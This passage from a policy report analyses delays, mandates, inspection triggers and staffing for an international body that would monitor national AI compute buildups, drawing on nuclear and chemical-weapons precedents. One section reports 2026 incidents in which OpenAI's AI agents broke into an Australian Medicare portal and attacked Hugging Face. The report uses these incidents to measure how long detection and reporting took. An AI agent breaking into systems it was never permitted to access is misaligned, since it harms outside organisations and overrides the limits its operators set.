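Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months a year later, because both countries keep adding chips. If the monitor takes ten months to notice cheating, it would catch a follower that cheats from the start in time, but would be about six weeks too late for one that begins a year in.

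The 12-month figure also depends on the gap between the countries. It is for a follower that has far less compute and gets most of its early progress by copying the leader. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research would catch up in 4.4 months.

Slow responses also make an agreement harder to sustain. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. With Gan's chosen payoffs, that happens after 18.9 months if the leader can restart immediately, 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

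The model also shows how much more warning demands than deterrence. Gan assumes that the monitor finds a breach at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is:

1 − e^(−m × w)

At the start of the pause, a rate of 0.0319 per month is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. It gives only a 32% chance of detection within the 12-month window, and the average wait for a finding is 31 months. A government might well find a one-in-three risk of being caught too high. But a rival relying on that monitor would get no warning in time in two cases out of three. For a 90% chance of detection within the window, the formula gives these average waits:

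12 months ÷ ln(10) = 5.2 months

3 months ÷ ln(10) = 1.3 months

If the danger is a three-month training run on redirected chips, the monitor has to notice within about six weeks on average, and that is soon enough only if the other four stages take no time.

Gan's catch-up times rest on illustrative inputs. They also assume that the leader has stopped developing AI, so they don't apply directly to an early-warning agreement under which both sides continue. However, a cheat with more chips should still need less time to catch up.

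### How far AI advances during a delay

A delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. One measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. If time horizons double every four months, a 12-month delay spans three doublings:

2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

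If the best models could handle eight-hour tasks when a monitor saw the first sign, they could handle 64-hour tasks a year later. Over the full 17-month chain of delays, the length of the tasks they could handle would grow about nineteenfold.

The rate is quite uncertain. With its older set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. Changing the tasks and test software raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post about the update, puts current growth at tenfold a year, compared with METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months.

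| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate, according to *METR Time Horizons* | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| METR, new tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 7 times |
| METR, old tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 | 5 times |
| METR's earlier estimate | 7 months | 1.7 | 3 times |

The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. It is hard to tell from METR's tasks whether growth has slowed, because the best models can now complete tasks long enough that METR's measurements become unreliable. The trend also describes released models. A company that had just doubled its research compute might advance faster than the trend.

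### Delays measured in 2026

No monitor has yet had to warn of a decisive AI buildup, so nobody has measured the full delay between a first sign and a response. The nearest evidence comes from two incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The incident reports show how long people took to notice something in their own records and pass it on.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* puts the total delay at 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's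 Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister later released.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
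| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | The same day |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 9 days after the email |

OpenAI found the breach while searching back through billions of agent runs. It had had the evidence since June, but nobody had looked at it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using about 7,000 GPUs, at more than $500,000 a day, to help review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

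The next month of delay was OpenAI's choice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had since learned it is better to share partial information. A monitoring body also has to choose between confirming a sign first and telling others straight away.

The Australian government was much faster once it had the email, but it lost time too. The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. A weekend then passed before they began to validate the report, and they rated the incident as low impact. Setting up a body in advance saves little time if nobody is required to inform it. Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, but the institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked that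 afternoon whether the agency had involved it.

OpenAI was quicker to recognise its agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. This took nine days from the start of the attack, compared with up to 55 in the Medicare case, most likely because Hugging Face noticed the attack and went public. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email.

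If a monitor took as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the 29-day run from the earlier example would be over before anyone noticed it, and a three-month run would have about a week left when the warning arrived. This comparison is rough, and the real delay could be shorter or longer. A large cluster training a model is easier to notice than one agent's visits to a website. But OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily, which a company hiding a buildup would not do, and a government can switch off a web portal far more easily than it can respond to a rival's lead in AI.

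### Which delays prior agreement can shorten

An agreement made before any warning can remove much of the waiting from the first four stages. The table applies invented time savings to the 17-month chain.

| Stage | Without prior agreement | With prior agreement | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 months | 0.5 months | Fortnightly reports of compute use |
| Confirm | 2 months | 0.5 months | Meters and logs already in place |
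| Gain access | 3 months | 0.25 months | A standing right to enter |
| Decide | 3 months | 0.5 months | An agreed definition of a breach, with a deadline |
| Act | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| **Total** | **17 months** | **5.75 months** | |

The margin for the new site rises from 4 months to more than 15. For the redirected chips, the response is still almost three months late, because acting takes four months by itself. If governments also prepared a response they could carry out within a month, the total delay would fall to 2.75 months, leaving about a week to spare.

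Equipment can speed up the first stage more than the others. Kimpson's current sensor typically needed only about three seconds, even though it waited until three of five consecutive readings looked suspicious. It was this fast because it was already on the chip and had a recording of permitted work. But the test did not include training that ran at the same time as permitted work.

Advance agreement has less effect on how long decisions take. In the War on the Rocks analysis, the parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow, and some triggers could work automatically. This would settle the rules, but the parties could still argue about whether the evidence is good enough, and a government that fears the consequences can prolong that argument.

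How quickly a country can respond depends partly on its hardware. A country that has paused development but kept its chips installed can restart quickly, and Gan's main example assumes it can do so instantly. A country that has to order chips and build a data centre will take many months, whatever agreements it has signed. It can shorten that delay only by paying beforehand for capacity it may never need.

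None of the ways to shorten the first three stages works for an undeclared site, since no one sends reports from it or installs meters there. If the site is in a country outside the agreement, inspectors also have no right to enter it. The other governments can still prepare their own decisions and responses, which would cut the total delay in the example from 17 months to 11.5, or to 14.5 if only the decision is faster and the response still takes four months.

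## Mandates and triggers agreed before an alarm

Prior agreement cut the illustrative chain of delays from 17 months to under six, because governments had already accepted reports, inspections and deadlines. The argument for accepting them before anybody is alarmed has four premises:

1. Evidence of a buildup will be ambiguous.
2. Acting on it will be costly.
3. Whoever it affects will dispute it.
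4. Negotiating a monitor's powers at that point will use up the warning margin.

If all four are true, governments should settle the monitor's powers and its first steps in advance.

Evidence of a buildup will usually be ambiguous, but it will be clearer if owners already have to declare large clusters and training runs, because failing to declare one is then a breach in itself. Agreeing on declarations early also saves time.

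Responding to an alarm with sanctions or a rival AI programme is very expensive, but sending a letter that asks for an explanation takes almost no money or effort. Governments may be willing to commit in advance to letters and inspections even if they would never promise sanctions.

The claims about disputes and negotiation are harder to judge in the abstract, but the IAEA's attempt to inspect two sites in North Korea is a test of both.

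### The inspection North Korea refused

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material, took effect only in April 1992. In April 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that North Korea had declared extracting a small quantity of plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990, at a plant still under construction. He said inspectors had sampled the plutonium and some of the leftover nuclear waste, and the two did not match. Their analysis suggested that the plant had extracted plutonium several times and that North Korea had not declared all of it, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

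The agency looked for waste from plutonium extraction because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, while extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At the Yongbyon nuclear centre, two officials visited a building that seemed to have one storey and to hold only military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a buried lower storey that looked like a waste store. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) notes that images taken before this site was covered showed a layout like that of other radioactive waste stores.

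The safeguards agreement gave the agency the right to request a special inspection of sites that North Korea had not declared, but the agency had never used this right at any such undeclared site.

| Date | Step | Days since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1992 | Blix asks informally for a visit to both sites, with samples | 0 |
| 9 January 1993 | The agency cites its right to special inspections | 39 |
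| 9 February | The agency formally requests a special inspection | 70 |
| 25 February | The agency's Board of Governors backs the request | 86 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty | 101 |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in breach and refers the case to the Security Council | 121 |

North Korea disputed the evidence. It called both sites military and cited a military exercise in South Korea as a reason to keep inspectors out. In a statement that the IAEA circulated, it accused the United States and the agency's staff of using safeguards as leverage to strangle its political system. Such a reaction is unusual. Blix told the Security Council that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. A compute monitor can probably expect to clear up most companies' errors in the same way, and to face serious disputes only in the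 few cases that matter most.

Negotiating powers from scratch would have been too slow. North Korea took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, so an agency that had first asked for inspection rights in 1992 would have had none to invoke in February 1993. But people may hesitate to use a power they already have. In this case, the agency spent 70 days on informal requests because, Blix said, an informal visit seemed less dramatic and more acceptable to North Korea.

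Inspectors never got into the two sites, but because the agreement gave them the right to inspect, North Korea's refusal was a clear breach, even though nobody outside the country knew how much plutonium it had. The Board reached its finding only 51 days after the formal request, though it had to improvise. In a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a speaker says that satellite pictures persuaded the Board, which had never before sat through a presentation of this kind. The founders of a compute monitor could save time by agreeing beforehand on whether members will accept such pictures as evidence.

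Governments then failed to get an answer. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, according to WISE International. The IAEA reported that inspections stopped after September. By May 1994, the Security Council had known of the breach for almost 14 months. That month, according to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, workers unloaded some 8,000 used fuel rods from the reactor in a way that made it impossible to measure how much plutonium the country had produced.

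### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

The IAEA's own staff asked for the inspection in North Korea. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, only a member state can ask for the equivalent, called a challenge inspection. Article IX gives every member the right to demand one anywhere in another member's territory. The state needs only a concern about compliance, and it does not have to reveal its sources.

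The voting rule strongly favours inspection. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. Blocking an inspection takes 31 of the 41 members' votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to allow it.

The deadlines are also short. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must then let the team into the site within 108 hours, under limits that protect unrelated secrets, and the inspection can last 84 hours. With the minimum notice:

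12 + 108 = 120 hours, or 5 days, to get inside

120 + 84 = 204 hours, or 8.5 days, to finish

A compute monitor with the same rights would gain access within a quarter of a month, the target in the earlier illustration. However, Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. The power appears to have stayed unused since.

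Tucker says states hesitate to request inspections because of politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The treaty lets a state keep its sources secret, but inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, and whatever the Executive Council learns is likely to leak. Many countries would also take offence at a request made without private talks first, but such talks give a guilty state time to remove evidence.

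An inspection that finds nothing also carries a risk. Tucker considered it unlikely that inspectors would find a "smoking gun", such as filled munitions, though they might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. A badly run first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility, and so could never holding one. Each year without a request probably makes a first request less likely, because it would look more like a hostile act.

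On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. If Syria had cooperated, the treaty's deadlines would have allowed inspectors into a suspect site within that week. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the first time the chemical-weapons organisation formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, which it did through a separate investigation team. The team blamed Syrian government forces for attacks in March 2017, and the Executive Council took up the finding in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks.

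The two precedents suggest that a compute monitor's own staff should be able to request inspections. Staff have no intelligence sources to protect and no territory on which a rival could retaliate. But they can be overcautious, as the 70 days in 1992 and 1993 show, so they also need deadlines.

### What a mandate has to settle

A mandate needs to specify what the body monitors, what data it receives, where it may inspect, who may request an inspection, who receives its warnings, how members vote and how thresholds change. Two proposals for AI differ greatly on these points.

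*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban large training runs. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor compliance under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

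In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would both promote and monitor AI. It would grow in five phases out of national AI safety institutes and international summits. Under a separate agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

| Question | Coalition Technical Body (Scher and colleagues) | International AI Agency (Belfield) |
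|---|---|---|
| What does it monitor? | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and training runs above 10^22 FLOP | The largest clusters and training runs |
| What data does it receive? | Training code and data before each run, and a chip register at least every 90 days | Company publications, then remote checks that do not reveal the content of the work |
| Where may it inspect? | Declared sites continuously, and suspected sites within 24 hours of the Council's call | The largest data centres, in the final phase |
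| Who may request an inspection? | Any member, or the Executive Council | Not specified |
| Who receives warnings? | The United States and China receive everything | Not specified |
| How do members vote? | By consensus, with a veto for each Council member | Not specified |
| How do thresholds change? | The director-general can act alone for 30 days, then needs the Council | States agree on them, partly at AI summits |

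MIRI's draft is much closer to a working mandate, but its voting rule is a serious weakness. Scher and his co-authors base their challenge inspections on the chemical-weapons treaty but require the Executive Council's consensus for each one. Stopping a chemical-weapons inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, whereas under the draft the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory with a single vote. The draft also lets a member take military action against AI hardware as a last resort, with the Council reviewing it only afterwards, so a member needs the Council's prior consent to inspect a suspected site but not to attack it.

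The veto matters less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would both have continuing access. The two countries might also refuse to sign without it. As a compromise, an early-warning body could let each power refuse an inspection but automatically report any refusal to every member as a warning. That would preserve what worked in 1993, when the refusal itself established the breach.

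Belfield's slower route requires less of governments at the start. He points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. But a body that leaves its inspection powers until last can do little if an alarm comes early. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. It could then watch the leading American companies closely, but would depend on satellites and intelligence to monitor China, the country its members worry about most. Withholding new chips would be a credible penalty for a state that relies on imports, though it wouldn't affect chips already installed.

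Both proposals face the same problem: governments have little reason to grant intrusive powers before an alarm. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and want a text ready for when it does. A finished draft would save some negotiating time, though far less than a signed agreement. They also describe a gradual path in which the United States and China would first notify each other of major training runs and exchange annual confidential reports on data-centre locations. These steps are close to an early-warning agreement and could begin long before either country accepted a ban.

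Any threshold in the mandate will become too high as algorithms improve. Members of the coalition MIRI proposes would hold a review conference every three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold left unchanged between conferences would be 27 times too high by the next one. The director-general's emergency authority to change the threshold would help, but a change would lapse after 30 days if either power objected. Members could instead adopt the voting rule from the chemical weapons treaty, so that the threshold would fall every year unless three quarters of them voted against lowering it.

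Belfield expects the threshold for national rules to rise, so that it always covers only a few of the largest systems. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger it is meant to detect. A threshold meant to catch anyone who reaches a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If the worry is one actor pulling ahead, it makes more sense to set the threshold as a share of the world's compute, and it would rise without a vote as that total grows.

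The mandate should also name an official in each government who receives warnings and must acknowledge them. OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

### A ladder of triggers

A false alarm does more harm at each successive step, so each step should require stronger evidence. The following ladder is an illustration. Its deadlines for answers and access come from the MIRI draft and the chemical-weapons treaty, and the other figures are invented.

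| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | One indicator past its trigger, such as a 20-point fall between reports in the share of compute serving customers, or an unregistered building with cooling for 10 MW | Nobody: the request is automatic | 2 days to send, 5 to answer |
| Site visit | No answer, or an answer that leaves the discrepancy unexplained and a second source of a different kind that supports the suspicion | The body's staff, unless three quarters of members object within 12 hours | 1 day to request, 5 to get inside, 3.5 to inspect |
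| Notification of governments | A visit that confirms an undeclared buildup, or a refusal to allow one | Nobody: the notification is automatic | 1 day |

If every step takes as long as it can, the ladder takes 17.5 days. Suppose a company moves half its chips to training on the first day of a two-week reporting period. The monitor may not see the change for 14 days, so governments might not hear of it for 31.5 days. By then, a three-month run would still have about two months to go, but the 29-day run would already be over. To warn of such short runs, the body would have to send governments a provisional notice when it asks its first question, and most of those notices would lead to no further action.

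The first step, a letter to the company, should be automatic because discretion at that point mostly produces delay. If every company that crosses the trigger gets the same letter, receiving one is not an accusation, and no official has to take responsibility for sending it. A site visit needs human judgement because the company may have an explanation that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. The automatic rule should set only a minimum response, leaving staff free to respond faster or to act when no indicator has crossed its trigger, for example if an engineer reports a secret project.

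Automatic sanctions or military responses would be much more dangerous, because an error in the data could start a confrontation that nobody had chosen.

False alarms threaten the body's reputation at every step. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, the first test flagged about 102, at most two of them real. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so visiting all 102 would take more than five years. A second, independent test left two or three buildings, few enough to inspect easily, which is why the ladder requires a second source. The chemical-weapons treaty also discourages frivolous requests, because its Executive Council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost.

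Companies may also stop just below a trigger. If the trigger is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a company with 99,000 avoids it and needs only about seven hours longer for the 29-day run. A trigger set at the level that worries the monitor is therefore nearly useless. If the trigger were 50,000 chips, staying below it would double the run to 58 days and give the monitor another month. However, the monitor would also have to question more ordinary companies.

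A company could instead split its chips between several sites. Scher and colleagues prohibit members from breaking up or moving clusters to escape the rules, which at least makes such splitting a breach if somebody finds it. Random checks below the trigger would help too. If a site had a 5% chance of a check each month, its chance of at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Governments may still break a promise to act, as the 14 months after the Board's finding suggest. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a leading country that catches another country cheating may even prefer at first not to restart its own programme. The ladder therefore ends with notification. The body's staff can ask questions, request visits and report refusals themselves, so governments can rely on those steps even when they don't trust each other to impose a penalty.

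## Staff and equipment in place before they are needed

The ladder of triggers allows five days to get inspectors into a suspect site. A monitoring body can meet that deadline only if it has already hired the inspectors, trained them and packed their instruments.

A monitoring body needs several kinds of specialist from the first day. Imagery analysts have to tell an air-cooled condenser from a cooling tower. Energy analysts read permits and utility records. Chip and network engineers work out what a cluster could do and maintain the sensors attached to it. Model evaluators test the AI that the cluster produces. Inspectors visit sites, and lawyers draft the requests and answer the owners' objections. They all need secure premises, because no company will send its job logs to an office that a rival could easily hack.

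The body also needs baseline data, a record of what each site normally looks like and does. It cannot buy this record after an alarm. The satellite pictures that revealed a buried storey at Yongbyon were taken during the building's construction, and by 1992 it was too late to take them. Kimpson's current sensor needed a recording of permitted work before it could recognise anything else. Analysts should therefore start collecting images and power figures as soon as they are hired, even if the body does not yet have the right to inspect sites.

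Procedures need rehearsal too. A monthly test message would have exposed, at almost no cost, the neglected inbox that delayed OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach.

### Permanent staff, reserves and resident inspectors

A monitoring body can employ full-time staff at headquarters, train a reserve of specialists who keep their regular jobs, or station inspectors at the sites. In the table, "capture" means that overseers come to serve the interests of the people they oversee.

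| | Permanent staff | Trained reserve | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a site | Days | Probably one to three weeks | None |
| Cost | Full salaries all year | Training, plus pay when called | Full salaries at every site |
| Risk of capture | Moderate, since staff may hope for jobs in the industry | High if the usual employer builds AI, low if it is a university | High, since inspectors depend on their hosts every day |

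Resident inspectors are the fastest, but their numbers add up quickly. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five once they take leave and attend training. For the 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue:

99 sites × 5 inspectors = 495 inspectors

A reserve of inspectors makes sense for surges in demand. Suppose one permanent team needs three weeks for each inspection, including travel and the report. It could do about 17 a year, so two teams could handle the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft treaty allows in any one country. But two teams could not visit six suspect sites in the same week, and keeping four more on full salary for that possibility would be wasteful.

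A sensible mix is probably a permanent core staff, a larger reserve, and resident inspectors at only the few biggest sites, where operators can switch chips to a different use overnight. Rotating the resident inspectors every year or so would limit the risk that they start to serve the operators' interests, though each new inspector would need time to learn the site.

### A monitoring network for a treaty not yet in force

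The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. CTBTO (2026) lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US and Russia* (2026).

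In November 1996, the states that had signed the treaty set up a preparatory commission without waiting for the others. Its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. The commission usually goes by CTBTO, the name of the organisation it is preparing. Its main technical job is to build and run a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions.

The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 293 of the stations, or 91%, were certified at the end of 2025. Some stations record shockwaves in the ground, and others record sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of these also test for radioactive gases. Ground shockwaves can reveal an explosion's location within hours, and radioactive gas can later show that it was nuclear.

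The network detected every nuclear test North Korea declared, including the smallest, according to Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, in *Less testing was a choice*. AP counts six North Korean tests. Floyd also says that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. All the signatories receive the time, place, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours.

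But the organisation cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Even then, a member would have to request the inspection and the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which the network is less likely to detect or identify. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, but the organisation could not send inspectors to check.

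The organisation cannot appoint inspectors yet, but at the end of 2025 it had a roster of 140 "surrogate inspectors" and was training another 96 people. They came from 74 countries. Only 33 of the organisation's 325 employees work in the inspection division, about one for every seven people on the roster or in training.

In October 2026 about 250 experts met in Namibia to practise a full inspection for a suspected nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment for the six-week exercise (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Teams had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The exercise followed years of smaller field activities, including a 2024 rehearsal in Hungary (Scoop,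 *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*).

Exercises of this size are rare. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) quotes the inspection director as saying that the Namibia exercise was only the third in 30 years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It was delayed because Sri Lanka, the original host, withdrew in February 2025. An inspector who trained for the Jordan exercise might have waited 12 years for another chance to practise all the parts of an inspection together.

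The CTBTO shows that governments will pay for monitoring long before they agree to inspections. An AI monitoring body could also start with monitoring alone, using satellite images and a shared database of sites. Its results would be more ambiguous than the CTBTO's, because few other events resemble a large nuclear explosion.

### UNMOVIC's nineteen days

UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, had the opposite problem. The UN Security Council gave it the right to search Iraq for banned weapons, but Iraq refused to admit it for almost three years. Its head, Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the dispute with North Korea, used the wait to build a core staff in New York, train a roster of more than 200 experts from many countries, study the records of earlier inspections and buy satellite images.

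| Date | Event | Days since Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1999 | Resolution 1284 creates UNMOVIC | – |
| 8 November 2002 | Resolution 1441 demands immediate access to all sites | 0 |
| 13 November | Iraq accepts | 5 |
| 18 November | Blix and an advance team arrive in Baghdad | 10 |
| 27 November | Inspections begin | 19 |
| 18 March 2003 | The inspectors leave Iraq | 130 |
| 20 March | The US-led invasion begins | 132 |

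Resolution 1441 allowed 45 days for inspections to resume, and UNMOVIC resumed them in 19. It could hardly have done so if Blix had started recruiting on 8 November, because he would have had less than three weeks to find experts, train them and plan their visits. If inspectors started work 19 days into the 29-day training run, ten days of it would remain.

Iraq, however, admitted the inspectors when the United States was threatening war, and no amount of training would have gotten them in without that threat.

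Even with preparation, the inspectors also could not prove that the weapons did not exist. They found no stockpiles, but Iraq could not account for all the material it had once possessed. Blix told the Security Council that missing records did not prove the weapons were still there, but that he could not rule out the possibility. On 7 March 2003 he said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies were unwilling to wait, and invaded 13 days later. A long American-led search after the invasion also found no stockpiles.

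A compute monitor could easily end up in the same position. Its inspectors might arrive on time and find nothing, while a rival government remained convinced that there was a hidden cluster elsewhere. Its founders can reduce this danger by agreeing how many unaccounted-for chips they will tolerate, but they can't make a frightened government keep to the agreement.

### Which AI verification tools are ready

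UNMOVIC's inspectors could use well-tested instruments for sampling chemicals and detecting radiation, but much of the equipment for monitoring AI is still experimental. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart thought most other methods needed years of research and development.

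Baker and colleagues published their six layers of verification the following year. The table combines both sets of judgements with later results.

| Tool | State of readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Ready | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready or nearly so | Evidence that they work against a loyal team |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Close | Minor changes to existing equipment |
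| Power sensors | Prototypes | Trials at working data centres and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Taps on the network between chips | In development | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the traffic |
| Security features inside chips | Partly available | Protection against a determined state |
| Proofs of which model gave a reply | Prototype | A large cut in cost |

The limits on data links work because chips exchange far more data in training than in answering customers. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. They could still answer questions, but they would be very inefficient as part of a larger training run. The limits restrict what the owner can do, so they suit a cap on training better than an early-warning agreement.

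FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The tool is far from routine use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

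Proving every reply would therefore be absurdly expensive, but a monitor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If it chose one reply in 1,000:

72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2% more compute

94 ÷ 1,000 = 9.4% more compute

The proofs might be affordable. They would help a monitor check the share of compute that a company says it uses to serve customers, but they would not show what the other chips in the building were doing.

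Estimates of readiness conflict in several places. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell training from inference by power use if a state were trying to cheat. Later simulations by Kimpson and his co-authors are more encouraging. Baker and colleagues hoped power sensors could also help check whether the declared jobs account for all of a site's compute, but Baker's later work with Kimpson and Graham suggests power readings alone are too weak for that.

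Scher and Thiergart also estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The device would sit beside an AI chip and check, for example, that the contents of the chip's memory matched the declared job. Two years later, the field as a whole was still immature. The estimated development time starts only when somebody funds a team, so nearly all of it may still lie ahead.

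Some equipment takes time to agree on as well as to build. One way to check a job log is to rerun part of a declared job and see whether the result matches. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small clusters that both sides would guard, so that neither could steal the other's code. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". Rival governments would have to examine every component, and they are unlikely to do that quickly during a crisis.

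### Money and people for AI monitoring

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, published by the Institute for Progress in 2026, proposes building this capacity in the United States mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. CAISI would place some of its staff inside the leading AI companies and report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

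For comparison, the CTBTO had a 2025 budget of $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar:

$139.3 million ÷ 325 employees = about $429,000 per employee

$84 million ÷ 184 employees = about $457,000 per employee

The averages are similar, but they cover different expenses. The CTBTO has to maintain stations on remote islands, while CAISI would need compute to test models. The CTBTO's figures are also for an organisation that already exists, whereas CAISI's are a target.

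Official figures for AI institutes are patchy and hard to compare. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but this was initial funding, not an annual budget. The American budget law for 2024 set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, less than an eighth of what the Institute for Progress now recommends. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them work on regulation or on promoting AI, so far fewer would be available to watch for a buildup.

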